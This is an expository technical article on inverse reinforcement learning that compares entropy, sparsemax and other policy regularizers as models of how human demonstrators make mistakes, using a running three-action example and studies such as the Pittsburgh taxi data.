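# Policy regularizers as models of human error in inverse reinforcement learning

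## How a policy regularizer becomes a prediction about mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person wants from what they do. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible event, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. It suits tasks that people perform easily but struggle to specify, such as walking and driving (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

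In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early large application, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They set out to recover the costs that the drivers attached to turns, speeds and kinds of road. Each driver is a demonstrator, a person whose behaviour serves as data. The state is the road segment a driver is on, and the actions are the turns open to her there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The action value, Q, is the total reward she can expect from taking an action now and continuing from there.

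To infer rewards from recorded turns, the observer needs an assumption about how action values become choices. The simplest is that the demonstrator always takes the action with the highest value. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made that assumption in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the task is to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". This assumption fits taxi drivers badly. When Ziebart and colleagues predicted the fastest route for each of 7,403 test trips, the prediction covered at least 90 percent of the driver's actual route on only 43 percent of trips. The best route under the reward they had learned did so on 53 percent. Some of the remaining trips may contain errors, and some may reflect things the drivers knew that were missing from the road data.

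A model that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly rational gives every inferior action a probability of zero, so a single mistake rules out the true reward function. It also allows trivial solutions. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it can rationalise any demonstrator, as *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) points out.

A small example, used throughout, shows how these problems combine. There is one state and three actions, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. A demonstrator takes A ninety-eight times and B and C once each. All hundred choices are optimal only if the three actions have equal rewards, so an observer who assumes optimality has to conclude that the demonstrator does not care which action she takes, even though she chose A almost every time.

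### The regularized choice problem

The usual remedy is to assume that the demonstrator maximises something slightly different from expected reward. A policy regularizer, written Ω, is a convex function of the action probabilities that the modeller subtracts from expected reward. The temperature, τ, is the weight on it. In a single state the demonstrator then chooses the probabilities π(a) that solve

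$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\tau\,\Omega(\pi).$$

With three actions, the possible policies form a triangle. Each corner represents always choosing one action, and the centre represents choosing all three equally often. Expected value is a flat, tilted surface over the triangle, so its highest point is a corner. If two actions tie for the highest value, the whole edge between their corners is optimal. If all three tie, the whole triangle is optimal, which is why a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. A convex penalty is shaped like a bowl, and the common ones are lowest at the centre. Subtracting the penalty from expected value gives a dome with a single highest point, usually inside the triangle. At a temperature near zero, this point is at or next to the corner for A. As the temperature rises, it moves towards the centre, where reward no longer affects the policy.

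Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, put this in general form. They require Ω to be strongly convex, which means that the bowl has at least some minimum curvature everywhere. Their main tool is the convex conjugate Ω\*, which takes a list of action values and returns the height of the summit, that is, the best achievable value of expected reward minus penalty. The optimal policy is the gradient of that function:

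$$\pi^{*}=\nabla\Omega^{*}(Q/\tau).$$

Geist and colleagues omit the temperature τ from their notation. Their result still holds with a temperature, with the values divided by τ, because multiplying a strongly convex penalty by a positive number keeps it strongly convex, as *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes.

The probability of an action equals the rate at which the best achievable total rises as that action becomes more valuable. In the example at temperature 1 with the Shannon entropy penalty, raising the value of B from 1.5 to 1.51 raises the best achievable total by about 0.0035. That is 0.35 of the improvement, which matches B's probability of 0.35. They match because the demonstrator benefits from an improvement in B only when she takes B, and for a small improvement the gain from readjusting her policy is negligible.

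The same result holds when actions affect later steps, provided the action value includes future penalties as well as future rewards. Geist and colleagues prove that exactly one policy is then optimal, and that the gradient formula gives it in every state. They also prove that if the penalty, including the temperature, always lies between L and U, the regularized policy's expected reward is at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) below the best possible. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on each step relative to the one before. For three actions, Shannon entropy and temperature 1, U − L is about 1.10. In the one-state example nothing follows the choice, so the bound is also 1.10, and the actual shortfall is 0.33. The bound does not depend on how bad C is. Even if C were worth −1,000, the expected loss would stay below 1.10, because the model makes ruinous actions extremely rare. This is a strong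 assumption about people, and a modeller who uses the regularizer makes it, intentionally or not.

Each reward now has only one optimal policy, so a constant reward can no longer explain all behavior. If the penalty treats all actions alike, a constant reward predicts that every action is equally likely, which fits only a demonstrator who spreads her choices evenly. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, stress that many rewards still share the same optimal policy. The example shows the simplest case, where adding 10 to the values 2, 1.5 and 0 leaves the choices unchanged because they depend only on the differences between values.

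### What the shape of the penalty decides

Once the action values and the temperature are fixed, everything the model predicts about mistakes comes from Ω. Economists have studied the one-state problem under the name of perturbed utility. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, take a penalty that applies the same convex cost function c to the probability of each action and adds up the results. At the summit the demonstrator cannot gain by moving a sliver of probability from one action to another. For any two actions that she takes with positive probability, this means

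$$Q(A)-Q(B)=\tau\,\bigl[c'(\pi(A))-c'(\pi(B))\bigr],$$

where c′ is the slope of the cost function. Because c is convex, its slope rises with probability, so the better action must have the higher probability. Every penalty of this family therefore implies that expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A demonstrator who regularly prefers a worse action to a better one does not fit the family at all, at any temperature. Accommodating her takes a penalty that treats actions unequally, such as one that pulls her towards a habit.

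The shape of the curve determines how much rarer worse mistakes are, and its slope near zero determines whether the policy rules out any actions entirely. If the slope falls without limit as the probability shrinks, it is always worth giving an action some small probability, however bad the action is, so the policy never rules any out. If the slope at zero is finite, a sufficiently bad action drops out of the support, which is the set of actions the policy takes with probability above zero.

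At temperature 1, Shannon entropy produces the softmax rule, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 57, 35 and 8 percent. A quadratic penalty, with c equal to half the squared probability, produces the sparsemax rule, which gives 75, 25 and 0 percent. Fudenberg and colleagues also mention a logarithmic penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability, which the economist John Harsanyi used in 1973 and which gives 42, 35 and 23 percent. The same temperature means a different amount of noise under each penalty, so the overall levels of error are not comparable. The relative frequency of the two mistakes, B and C, is more informative. B is about one and a half times as common as C under the logarithmic penalty and four and a half times as common under Shannon entropy, while C never happens under the quadratic penalty.

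IRL research has mostly settled this question by convention. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops its statistical theory for Shannon entropy and lists other regularizers as future work.

### Four readings of one formula

The formula fixes the probabilities and leaves open where the randomness comes from. At least four different stories lead to it.

One possibility is that the demonstrator randomises on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), who asked people to choose from two identical menus of consumer goods at the same time. Some deliberately picked different items, which a change of taste between the choices cannot explain. A possible motive is hedging. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that their penalized objective is equivalent to that of a person who is unsure of her own tastes and imagines a hostile Nature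 setting the unknown part of each option's value. Nature is penalised for making an option worse, so it concentrates on the options she is likely to choose and leaves larger bonuses on the others. With Shannon entropy, the bonuses in the example are 0.55 for A, 1.05 for B and 2.55 for C. Added to the values of 2, 1.5 and 0, they bring all three actions to 2.55, so she has no reason to change her probabilities. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) develops the same idea for reinforcement learning, with an adversary who alters the rewards.

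The randomness may also come from differences between people. Suppose each member of a population adds a private taste, hidden from the observer, to the common value of each action, and then takes whichever action is best for her. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) sets out the mathematics of such random utility models. The population's average satisfaction is a convex function of the common values, and its gradient gives the share of people choosing each action. This is the same gradient formula as before, and the matching penalty is the convex conjugate of average satisfaction. If the private tastes are independent draws from the type 1 extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the penalty is Shannon entropy. The 35 percent who take B are then people for whom B is best, so nobody has made a mistake.

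A third route assumes that the demonstrator does not know the values of the options when she starts, and that finding out takes time or effort, so she stops before she is certain. Economists call this rational inattention. Fosgerau and colleagues start from Matějka and McKay's (2015) result that if the cost of information follows Shannon's measure, choices take the softmax form, with each option's weight multiplied by how often the person chooses it overall. When the options look alike in advance, those multipliers are equal and drop out. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) proves a corresponding equivalence for a wider class of information costs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) points out that an inattentive person cannot foresee her own choice, unlike the members of a population with settled tastes, and combines the two accounts because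 real data probably contain both.

Finally, the randomness may represent the observer's uncertainty. Ziebart and colleagues chose Shannon entropy for this reason. They wanted a distribution over routes that reproduces the average features of the recorded trips, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and is otherwise "no more committed to any particular path" than the data require. That is the distribution with the highest entropy. If an observer of A, B and C knows only that the demonstrator earns 1.67 on average, many sets of probabilities fit. The one with the highest entropy is 57, 35 and 8 percent, the same numbers as before, but they now describe the observer's cautious forecast of a demonstrator who could be following a fixed schedule.

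IRL texts easily shift from one interpretation of an algorithm to another. Gleave and Toyer write that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm "model suboptimal demonstrator actions as random mistakes", and a few pages later they derive the same algorithm from the principle of maximum entropy, which involves no claim about mistakes. This shift is harmless when the aim is to predict behaviour, but it matters once somebody acts on the inferred reward. Suppose that A, B and C are routes, and that a navigation service sees 35 percent of trips use B. If those drivers lacked the time to compare routes, sending them along A helps them. If they have their own reasons for preferring B, the same advice overrides their preferences. A driver who likes to vary her route has also made no error by her own standards, though she gives up some expected reward. Under the maximum entropy interpretation, the service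 has learned nothing about errors and should collect more data.

So the randomness is error in the ordinary sense only if it arises because thinking takes effort, or because carrying out a choice carefully does. In either case, the person would have done better if that effort were not needed. Choices from one fixed set of options cannot establish that this explanation is right, because Fosgerau and colleagues prove that any random utility model in their broad class has a rational inattention model with identical choice probabilities, and vice versa. Economists face the same problem when they test theories of rational choice. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), which concerns a famous violation of expected utility theory, argues that no such test is possible on random choice data without some restriction on where the randomness comes from.

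Richer data help somewhat in telling these explanations apart. If one person's choices vary when the same situation is repeated, stable differences between people cannot be the only source of the variation. Changing the set of options can also help. Suppose C is worth 1.2 instead of 0, under the quadratic penalty at temperature 1. C gets 10 percent of the choices when offered against A alone, and none when B is added. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a population whose private tastes are independent draws from one distribution cannot produce this pattern. If some members prefer C to A and some prefer B to A, a few will still like C best when all three are offered.

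## Shannon entropy: every action keeps some probability

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is zero when the demonstrator always takes the same action and highest when she takes all actions equally often. The regularizer is entropy with the sign reversed, the sum of π(a) ln π(a) over the actions, so subtracting it from expected reward gives the demonstrator a bonus for being unpredictable. The cost of a single probability p is p ln p, and the slope of that cost is ln p + 1. With this slope, the condition for the summit becomes

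$$Q(A)-Q(B)=\tau\,[\ln\pi(A)-\ln\pi(B)],\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=e^{(Q(A)-Q(B))/\tau}.$$

This holds for every pair of actions, and the probabilities must add up to one. Only the softmax rule meets both requirements:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}.$$

At temperature 1, the values 2, 1.5 and 0 become weights of 7.39, 4.48 and 1. The weights add up to 12.87, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

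An exponential weight is never zero, so the rule gives every action some probability. If an action is worth 10 less than the best one, the demonstrator still takes it about once for every 22,000 times she takes the best. This causes a problem when she has never taken some action, because the fit keeps improving as the observer lowers that action's value, and the data place no lower bound on that value.

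Under softmax, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values, so equally bad actions are equally likely. A's lead of 0.5 over B makes A 1.65 times as likely. Overshooting an exit and leaving the motorway one exit early may each delay a driver by five minutes. Softmax then gives the two mistakes the same probability, even if absent-minded drivers make one of them far more often. Conversely, inference assigns equal values to actions that are taken equally often. At temperature 1, the demonstrator who took A ninety-eight times and B and C once each appears to value A 4.6 above the other two and to be indifferent between B and C, even though B is worth 1.5 more than C.

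The probabilities of bad actions also add up. Eight actions worth as little as C have a combined weight of 8, compared with 7.39 for A, so the demonstrator would take one of the eight more often than A. The effect grows quickly when the options are whole routes. Ten junctions with three turnings each make 59,049 routes, and even if one route is worth 10 more than every other, a softmax choice among routes misses it more than half the time.

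If the observer is free to choose the rewards, choices from one fixed set of options can never contradict the entropy model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward under the entropy bonus. At temperature 1, that reward can be the logarithm of each action's probability. To test the model, an experimenter has to change something, most simply the list of options.

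### Duplicated options

Under softmax, adding or removing other actions doesn't change the odds between A and B, because the other actions' weights appear only in the total, which cancels when one probability is divided by the other. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of human choice on it in 1959. A year later, the economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection now known as the red bus/blue bus problem.

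Suppose a commuter takes her car and a red bus equally often. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in color. Under IIA, the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, and the two buses are equally good, so softmax gives each vehicle a probability of one third. Her predicted car use therefore falls from a half to a third. Most people would expect her to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

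The same thing happens in the running example. If the modeller lists B twice, A's share falls from 57 to 43 percent and the two copies of B together rise to 52 percent. The list also affects the inferred reward. Suppose the demonstrator takes A 57 percent of the time and B 35 percent. An observer who counts B as one action infers that A is worth 0.5 more than B. If the observer counts B as two actions, each copy accounts for 17 percent of choices, and the inferred gap grows to 1.19. The increase, which is the logarithm of 2, comes entirely from how the observer listed the actions.

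*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested the bus problem on people. The study recruited 80 participants online and showed them a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could go around it by a route on the left or an equally long one on the right, and 47.5 percent chose the left. A second group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, which were similar to the original right-hand route and just as long. Softmax predicts from the first group's choices that the left route's share will fall to 23 percent, but it fell to 41 percent.

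The second group had 37 usable participants, so the result depends on about fifteen people going left where softmax predicted eight or nine. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from one small task with no real stakes. The rival model, in which similar routes share their weight, predicted no fall, and the data are consistent with that too. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes.

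How much softmax distorts inference depends on how many alternatives resemble the demonstration. An observer using softmax treats a demonstration as weak evidence if many similar routes exist, because each would have served nearly as well, and as strong evidence if there are few. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found that the observer recovered the reward better when her model matched the one that produced the data. They then asked twelve people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Because nobody can list every path an arm might take, the observer has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of paths. With samples of 100 paths or fewer, conclusions from a single demonstration varied more from one sample to the next under softmax than under the similarity model, but this difference disappeared with samples of 300 or more.

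### Pitis's axioms

IIA causes the bus problem, but it is also the main argument for softmax. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives both the softmax rule and the entropy bonus from a set of axioms. ("Boltzmann rationality" is another name for softmax choice.) For events that the environment decides, Pitis keeps standard expected utility theory, where a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. For the agent's own choices, he assumes IIA and monotonicity, and applies each to both the policy and the value of having a choice.

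For the policy, IIA means that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and monotonicity means that the better action is always more likely. Write ψ(d) for the odds when the difference is d. The odds of A over B, multiplied by the odds of B over C, must equal the odds of A over C. In the running example this means ψ(0.5) × ψ(1.5) = ψ(2). The axiom has to hold for all values, so

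$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)=\psi(d_1+d_2)$$

for any two differences. The only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, which gives ψ(d) = e^(d/τ) for some positive temperature. The numbers agree: 1.65 × 4.48 = 7.39.

The argument goes back to Luce and needs at least three actions. With only two, there is no third action to link their odds through, and many S-shaped curves besides the logistic also satisfy IIA. Experiments that offer only one pair of options therefore cannot test IIA.

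These assumptions determine what the agent does but not how much she values a menu of actions. In the example, she might value the menu of A, B and C at 1.67, the average reward she earns from it. Pitis's value axiom rules this out because it requires an action's probability to depend only on how much the menu's value would fall if that action were removed. If all the actions are equally good, removing one never changes the average reward, yet each action's probability is a half on a menu of two and a third on a menu of three.

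Together with the other axioms, this one forces the fall in value to be −τ ln(1 − π(a)). Building the menu up one action at a time then gives its total value,

$$V=\tau\ln\sum_a e^{Q(a)/\tau},$$

which is 2.55 in the example. The extra 0.88 above the average reward is the entropy of the policy. Pitis interprets it as an option premium, the value of choosing for oneself instead of having the same outcomes imposed with the same probabilities.

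This premium is hard to reconcile with the idea that softmax describes mistakes. If C, the worthless action, is removed, the demonstrator can no longer take it by accident, and her average reward rises from 1.67 to 1.81. But the value of her menu falls from 2.55 to 2.47. Someone who takes C only by mistake should want it removed, yet the entropy-regularized demonstrator would give up 0.08 of reward to keep it.

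Pitis uses the axioms to say how an artificial agent should choose, and contrasts this with Luce's aim of modelling people. He calls the value axiom a strong assumption on which the proof relies heavily, and he takes it as a premise that choice is valuable. He also expects IIA to fail when actions are similar. If a language model has eleven equally good answers to choose from and ten are paraphrases of each other, softmax gives the paraphrases 91 percent of the probability and the one distinct answer 9 percent. His remedy is the nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978. It groups similar actions, so that adding an action takes probability mainly from others in its group. The model can range from counting the two buses as one, in which case the commuter drives half the time, to counting them as two, which is ordinary softmax.

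Grouping does not fix every case, because IIA can fail even without duplicates. Pitis gives the example of an agent who is unsure what her options are worth and acts on a random guess drawn from her beliefs. She thinks one option is worth 2 or 5 and another 0 or 4, with even chances. She picks the first option three times out of four, so the odds are 3 to 1. If a third option is certainly worth 3, she picks it whenever both guesses are low, and the odds between the original two drop to 2 to 1. Acting on such guesses is an ordinary way to make a mistake, but no softmax rule with fixed values can reproduce the resulting choices.

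### Options as a reward in themselves

When actions lead to further choices, the option premium affects planning. The value of the next state includes the premium for the choices available there, and the demonstrator takes this into account when deciding whether to go. The result is the soft Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\tau\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

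Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning, uses the maximum of the action values instead of the logarithm of the sum. Belomestny and colleagues note that the two equations agree as the temperature falls to zero. At any higher temperature, the soft value is larger than the true value, by τ ln n when there are n equally good actions.

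Suppose a demonstrator reaches a fork, with no discounting and a temperature of 1. One path ends at once with a reward of 2. The other leads to a junction with ten endings, each worth 0. The junction's optimal value is 0, but its soft value is ln 10, or about 2.30, so the demonstrator prefers it. She takes the path to the junction with probability 10/(10 + e²), or about 0.575. If she applied softmax to the optimal values of 2 and 0, that probability would be about 0.12.

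A demonstrator could also plan with her own future mistakes in mind but without any bonus. The table compares the three ways of planning on the fork and on the value of reaching a state that offers A, B and C.

| How the demonstrator values later choices | State with A, B and C | Same state without C | Probability of the worthless branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the best action there | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
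| By her average reward, mistakes included | 1.67 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| By average reward plus entropy | 2.55 | 2.47 | 0.575 |

Once she reaches the state, all three rules give the same choice probabilities. They differ in how strongly the state attracts her beforehand.

Choosing the worthless branch 57.5 percent of the time is not a believable mistake for a person who can see all eleven endings. Distraction or haste might send her the wrong way at the fork, but it is hard to see why she would go wrong more often when that way has ten worthless endings instead of one. The prediction becomes stranger at very high temperatures, where the entropy-regularized demonstrator takes the branch with ten endings ten times in eleven because she spreads her choices evenly over complete paths. She acts like a person who picks a whole plan at random from a list and then carries it out, whereas a demonstrator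 with no regard for reward might be expected to toss a coin at the fork.

The behaviour makes more sense if the endings are not always worthless. Economists use the same equations in dynamic discrete choice models, where each option comes with a private bonus or penalty that the person discovers only on reaching the choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* sets out the equivalence. If each of the ten endings is worth 0 on average but varies in this way, the best of them will be worth 2.30 on average. Similarly, someone who does not yet know what she will feel like eating may do better to choose a street with ten mediocre restaurants than one fairly good restaurant. On this reading, the 57.5 percent reflects good planning rather than error.

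The entropy bonus therefore assumes that people prefer larger menus. *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that in the economists' version of the model, a person always prefers to add an item to a menu, however poor the item. The paper generalises the model with a parameter for choice aversion, under which the person would rather remove items whose value falls below a threshold. Their earlier *Recursive Stochastic Choice* (2012) calls one version "error-averse" because it penalises adding undesirable options. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) applies the idea to road networks with a penalty for the number of options at each junction. This also deals with overlapping routes, the traffic planner's version of the bus problem. In the fork example, a penalty of 2.30 at the ten-way junction would cancel the bonus and bring the probability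 of taking the worthless branch back to 12 percent.

When people plan over many steps, their detours appear to have a structure that uniform noise misses. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) studied Wikispeedia, an online game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another along the shortest path they can find. They modelled the players with the rule in the middle row of the table. When the model included only single clicks, changing the temperature barely affected the fit. Adding ready-made plans for reaching familiar pages, such as "United States" and "Europe", improved the fit markedly and raised the accuracy of identifying a player's target from 62 to 66 percent. The best version had about 150 such plans.

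A player who goes to a familiar page first may take a longer path than necessary, but she does not take every longer path equally often. Familiar pages also tend to have many links, so an option bonus might produce some of the same detours. Cundy and Filan did not test that explanation against theirs.

### What the taxi drivers showed

The option bonus entered IRL as a side effect of fixing another problem. When Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum entropy method in 2008, they objected that some earlier methods, which applied softmax to true values at each junction, treated equally good routes unequally. Suppose there are three equally good routes between two places, and two of them share their first turning. Softmax at each junction gives the route with its own turning 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. On the way back the shares may be different, because the routes divide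 in other places. The maximum entropy method applies softmax to complete routes, so each gets a third. The option bonus comes from the same step, because ten worthless endings each get a share of the probability too.

The 2008 method handled uncertain outcomes only approximately. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) made it exact by letting each action depend only on what the demonstrator has already seen, which led them to the soft Bellman equation. They justify the method with a guarantee that, among all forecasts matching the average features of the recorded behaviour, its forecast has the smallest worst-case loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. Like the original maximum entropy argument, this justification involves no claim about how people err or whether they enjoy having options.

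On the Pittsburgh taxi data, softmax over routes predicted drivers' routes better than softmax at each junction. The route model closely matched the driver's actual route on 53 percent of test trips, compared with 50.4 percent for the junction model, and gave a typical recorded route nearly three times as much probability. Both differences are statistically significant and support treating routes as wholes.

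They are weak evidence about bad routes, though. To save computing time and avoid loops, Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a fixed class of "reasonably good paths". Every poor route outside that class had zero probability, so the calculation left out the huge number of bad routes that makes the entropy bonus implausible. They had also discarded about 30 percent of the trips for being too short, too noisy or circular, and some of the circular trips may have been the drivers' worst mistakes.

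Much of the remaining randomness was probably not error. The model uses a single cost function for all 25 drivers, so differences in taste between drivers look like noise. The companion paper *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) attributes the variation its model leaves unexplained to influences the model does not observe. It also reports a survey in which 21 students chose among seven routes between two familiar places in six situations, including rush hour and after snow. No route received more than eight votes in any situation, and only six students chose the same route every time.

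The drivers' own records also support this. Given the destination, the model predicted 91.0 percent of turns correctly from the road network alone. Adding the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports raised the figure to 93.2 percent. About a quarter of the turns that had looked like departures from the best route were sensible responses to conditions that the first model left out. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021), which uses trajectory data from a large Brazilian city, goes further by assuming that every driver acts optimally and that all the randomness comes from rewards the observer cannot see. It obtains maximum entropy IRL as a special case.

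## Sparse regularizers: bad actions are never taken

Softmax gives every bad action a small probability, and its strangest predictions come from adding many of those probabilities together. A regularizer whose slope stays finite at zero avoids this, because an action that is bad enough then gets no probability at all. The best-known regularizers of this kind come from Tsallis entropy, which the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988 for physical systems that standard statistical mechanics describes poorly. da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, give the definition

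$$S_q(\pi)=k\,\frac{1-\sum_a \pi(a)^q}{q-1},$$

where k is a positive constant and q is the order. As q approaches 1, the fraction turns into Shannon entropy. The regularizer is this entropy with its sign reversed. Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium*, set k to 1/q for orders of 1 and above, which makes different orders easy to compare. With that scaling, any two actions that the demonstrator takes with positive probability satisfy

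$$Q(A)-Q(B)=\frac{\tau}{q-1}\,\bigl[\pi(A)^{q-1}-\pi(B)^{q-1}\bigr].$$

Order 2 is the quadratic penalty, less a constant.

### The sparsemax rule and its threshold

At order 2 the condition becomes very simple: the difference between two probabilities equals the difference between the two values, divided by the temperature. Every action in the support therefore has a probability of (Q(a) − θ)/τ, with the same threshold θ for all of them. For an action worth less than θ this formula gives a negative number, so the demonstrator never takes it. The result is the sparsemax rule:

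$$\pi(a)=\max\left\{\frac{Q(a)-\theta}{\tau},\,0\right\},\qquad \theta=\frac{\sum_{a\in S}Q(a)-\tau}{K}.$$

Here S is the support and K is the number of actions in it. The formula for θ follows from requiring the probabilities to add up to one.

The threshold and the support depend on each other, but *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2017) gives a rule that finds both. The rule ranks the actions from best to worst and adds them to the support one at a time, as long as the next action's value is above the current threshold. In the running example at temperature 1, A alone gives a threshold of 2 − 1 = 1. B's value is 1.5, so it is added, and the threshold becomes (3.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25. C's value is 0, so it is left out. A's probability is then 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, B's is 0.25 and C's is 0.

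Geometrically, the sparsemax policy is the point in the triangle of possible policies closest to the point (2, 1.5, 0), which lies outside the triangle. This closest point is on the edge between A and B, where C has probability zero. Raising the temperature shrinks the values towards zero, which moves the closest point towards the centre of the triangle. The demonstrator always takes A at temperatures up to 0.5, mixes A and B between 0.5 and 3.5, and sometimes takes C only above 3.5.

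With two actions and order q = 2, the better action has probability 1/2 + Δ/(2τ), where Δ is the gap between the actions' values and τ is the temperature. Once Δ reaches τ, the worse action has probability zero. For any order q > 1, this cut-off is at Δ = τ/(q − 1), so it grows as q approaches 1 and is infinite for Shannon entropy (q = 1).

Below order 1, by contrast, very bad actions are more likely than under softmax, because the slope of the penalty falls without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, and falls more steeply than under Shannon entropy. The table shows the running example at temperature 1, followed by a choice between two actions whose values differ by 10.

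| Order | A | B | C | How often she takes an action worth 10 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the logarithmic penalty) | 42% | 35% | 23% | once for every 10 times she takes the better one |
| 0.5 | 48% | 35% | 17% | once for every 35 |
| 1 (Shannon entropy) | 57% | 35% | 8% | once for every 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 33% | 0% | never |
| 2 (sparsemax) | 75% | 25% | 0% | never |

The orders make similar predictions about B, a minor mistake, but very different predictions about serious mistakes, which are rare in most data and matter most to anyone who acts on the inferred reward.

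### How sparsemax changes the predicted mistakes

Bad actions have zero probability, so adding more of them doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. A sparsemax demonstrator ignores eight actions as poor as C, and if one route out of 59,049 is worth 10 more than every other, she always takes it.

Sparsemax also gives the best action more probability than softmax does when many other actions are nearly as good. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0.5 less than the best one, at temperature 1. Softmax gives the best action a probability of 14 percent, while sparsemax gives it 55 percent. Under sparsemax, this probability stays above 50 percent however many such actions there are, because it must exceed the probability of each of them by 0.5, the difference in value.

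*Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) compares bounds on the expected loss of reward under the two regularizers. Under Shannon entropy the loss can reach τ ln n/(1 − γ), where τ is the temperature and n is the number of actions, so the bound grows without limit as actions are added. Under the quadratic penalty the bound is τ(n − 1)/(2n)/(1 − γ), which stays below τ/(2(1 − γ)) for any n. Nachum and colleagues worry that softmax policies may be unsafe to execute when there are many actions. Ruling out bad actions is a useful safety property in a machine, but in a model of a person it implies that she never makes a mistake that loses a lot of reward, which is a strong empirical claim.

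The bonus for having options also shrinks. Lee and colleagues show that the regularized value of a state exceeds the value of its best action by at most τ(n − 1)/(2n). At the fork between a reward of 2 and ten worthless endings, the bonus for the endings falls from 2.30 to 0.45. The remaining gap of 1.55 exceeds the temperature, so the demonstrator never takes the worthless branch, which she took 57.5 percent of the time under Shannon entropy. She also has no reason to give up reward to keep C available, since she never takes it.

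Sparse regularizers still have the red bus and blue bus problem, since three equally good vehicles get a third of the probability each. In the running example, listing B twice lowers A's share from 75 to 67 percent, which is a smaller fall than under softmax but has the same cause.

### One impossible choice

Under sparsemax with the true rewards and a temperature of 1, C has probability zero. So does any record that contains C, including that of the demonstrator who took A ninety-eight times and B and C once each. Assuming perfect rationality causes the same failure for any suboptimal action, while sparsemax causes it only for actions that are sufficiently bad. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) describes these zero probabilities as an additional difficulty in fitting sparse models, since they make the negative log-likelihood, the usual measure of misfit, infinite.

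An observer can explain the record by changing the rewards. At temperature 1, sparsemax reproduces it exactly if A is worth 0.97 more than B and C. But two actions with nonzero probability can never differ in value by more than the temperature, so the observer has to conclude that the worst thing the demonstrator ever did was only slightly worse than the best. If the observer keeps the true rewards and raises the temperature instead, C becomes possible only above 3.5, where sparsemax predicts A less than 57 percent of the time, far below the 98 percent in the record.

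Another fix is to add lapses, which are errors whose probability does not depend on how much reward they lose. Suppose three choices in a hundred are lapses, spread evenly over the three actions, and the demonstrator otherwise follows sparsemax at a temperature of 0.5 or less. With the true rewards, sparsemax always picks A, so the model predicts exactly 98, 1 and 1 percent. Neither softmax nor sparsemax alone can produce these percentages with the true rewards. But we can now infer from the record only that A's reward leads the others by at least the temperature, because any larger lead fits equally well.

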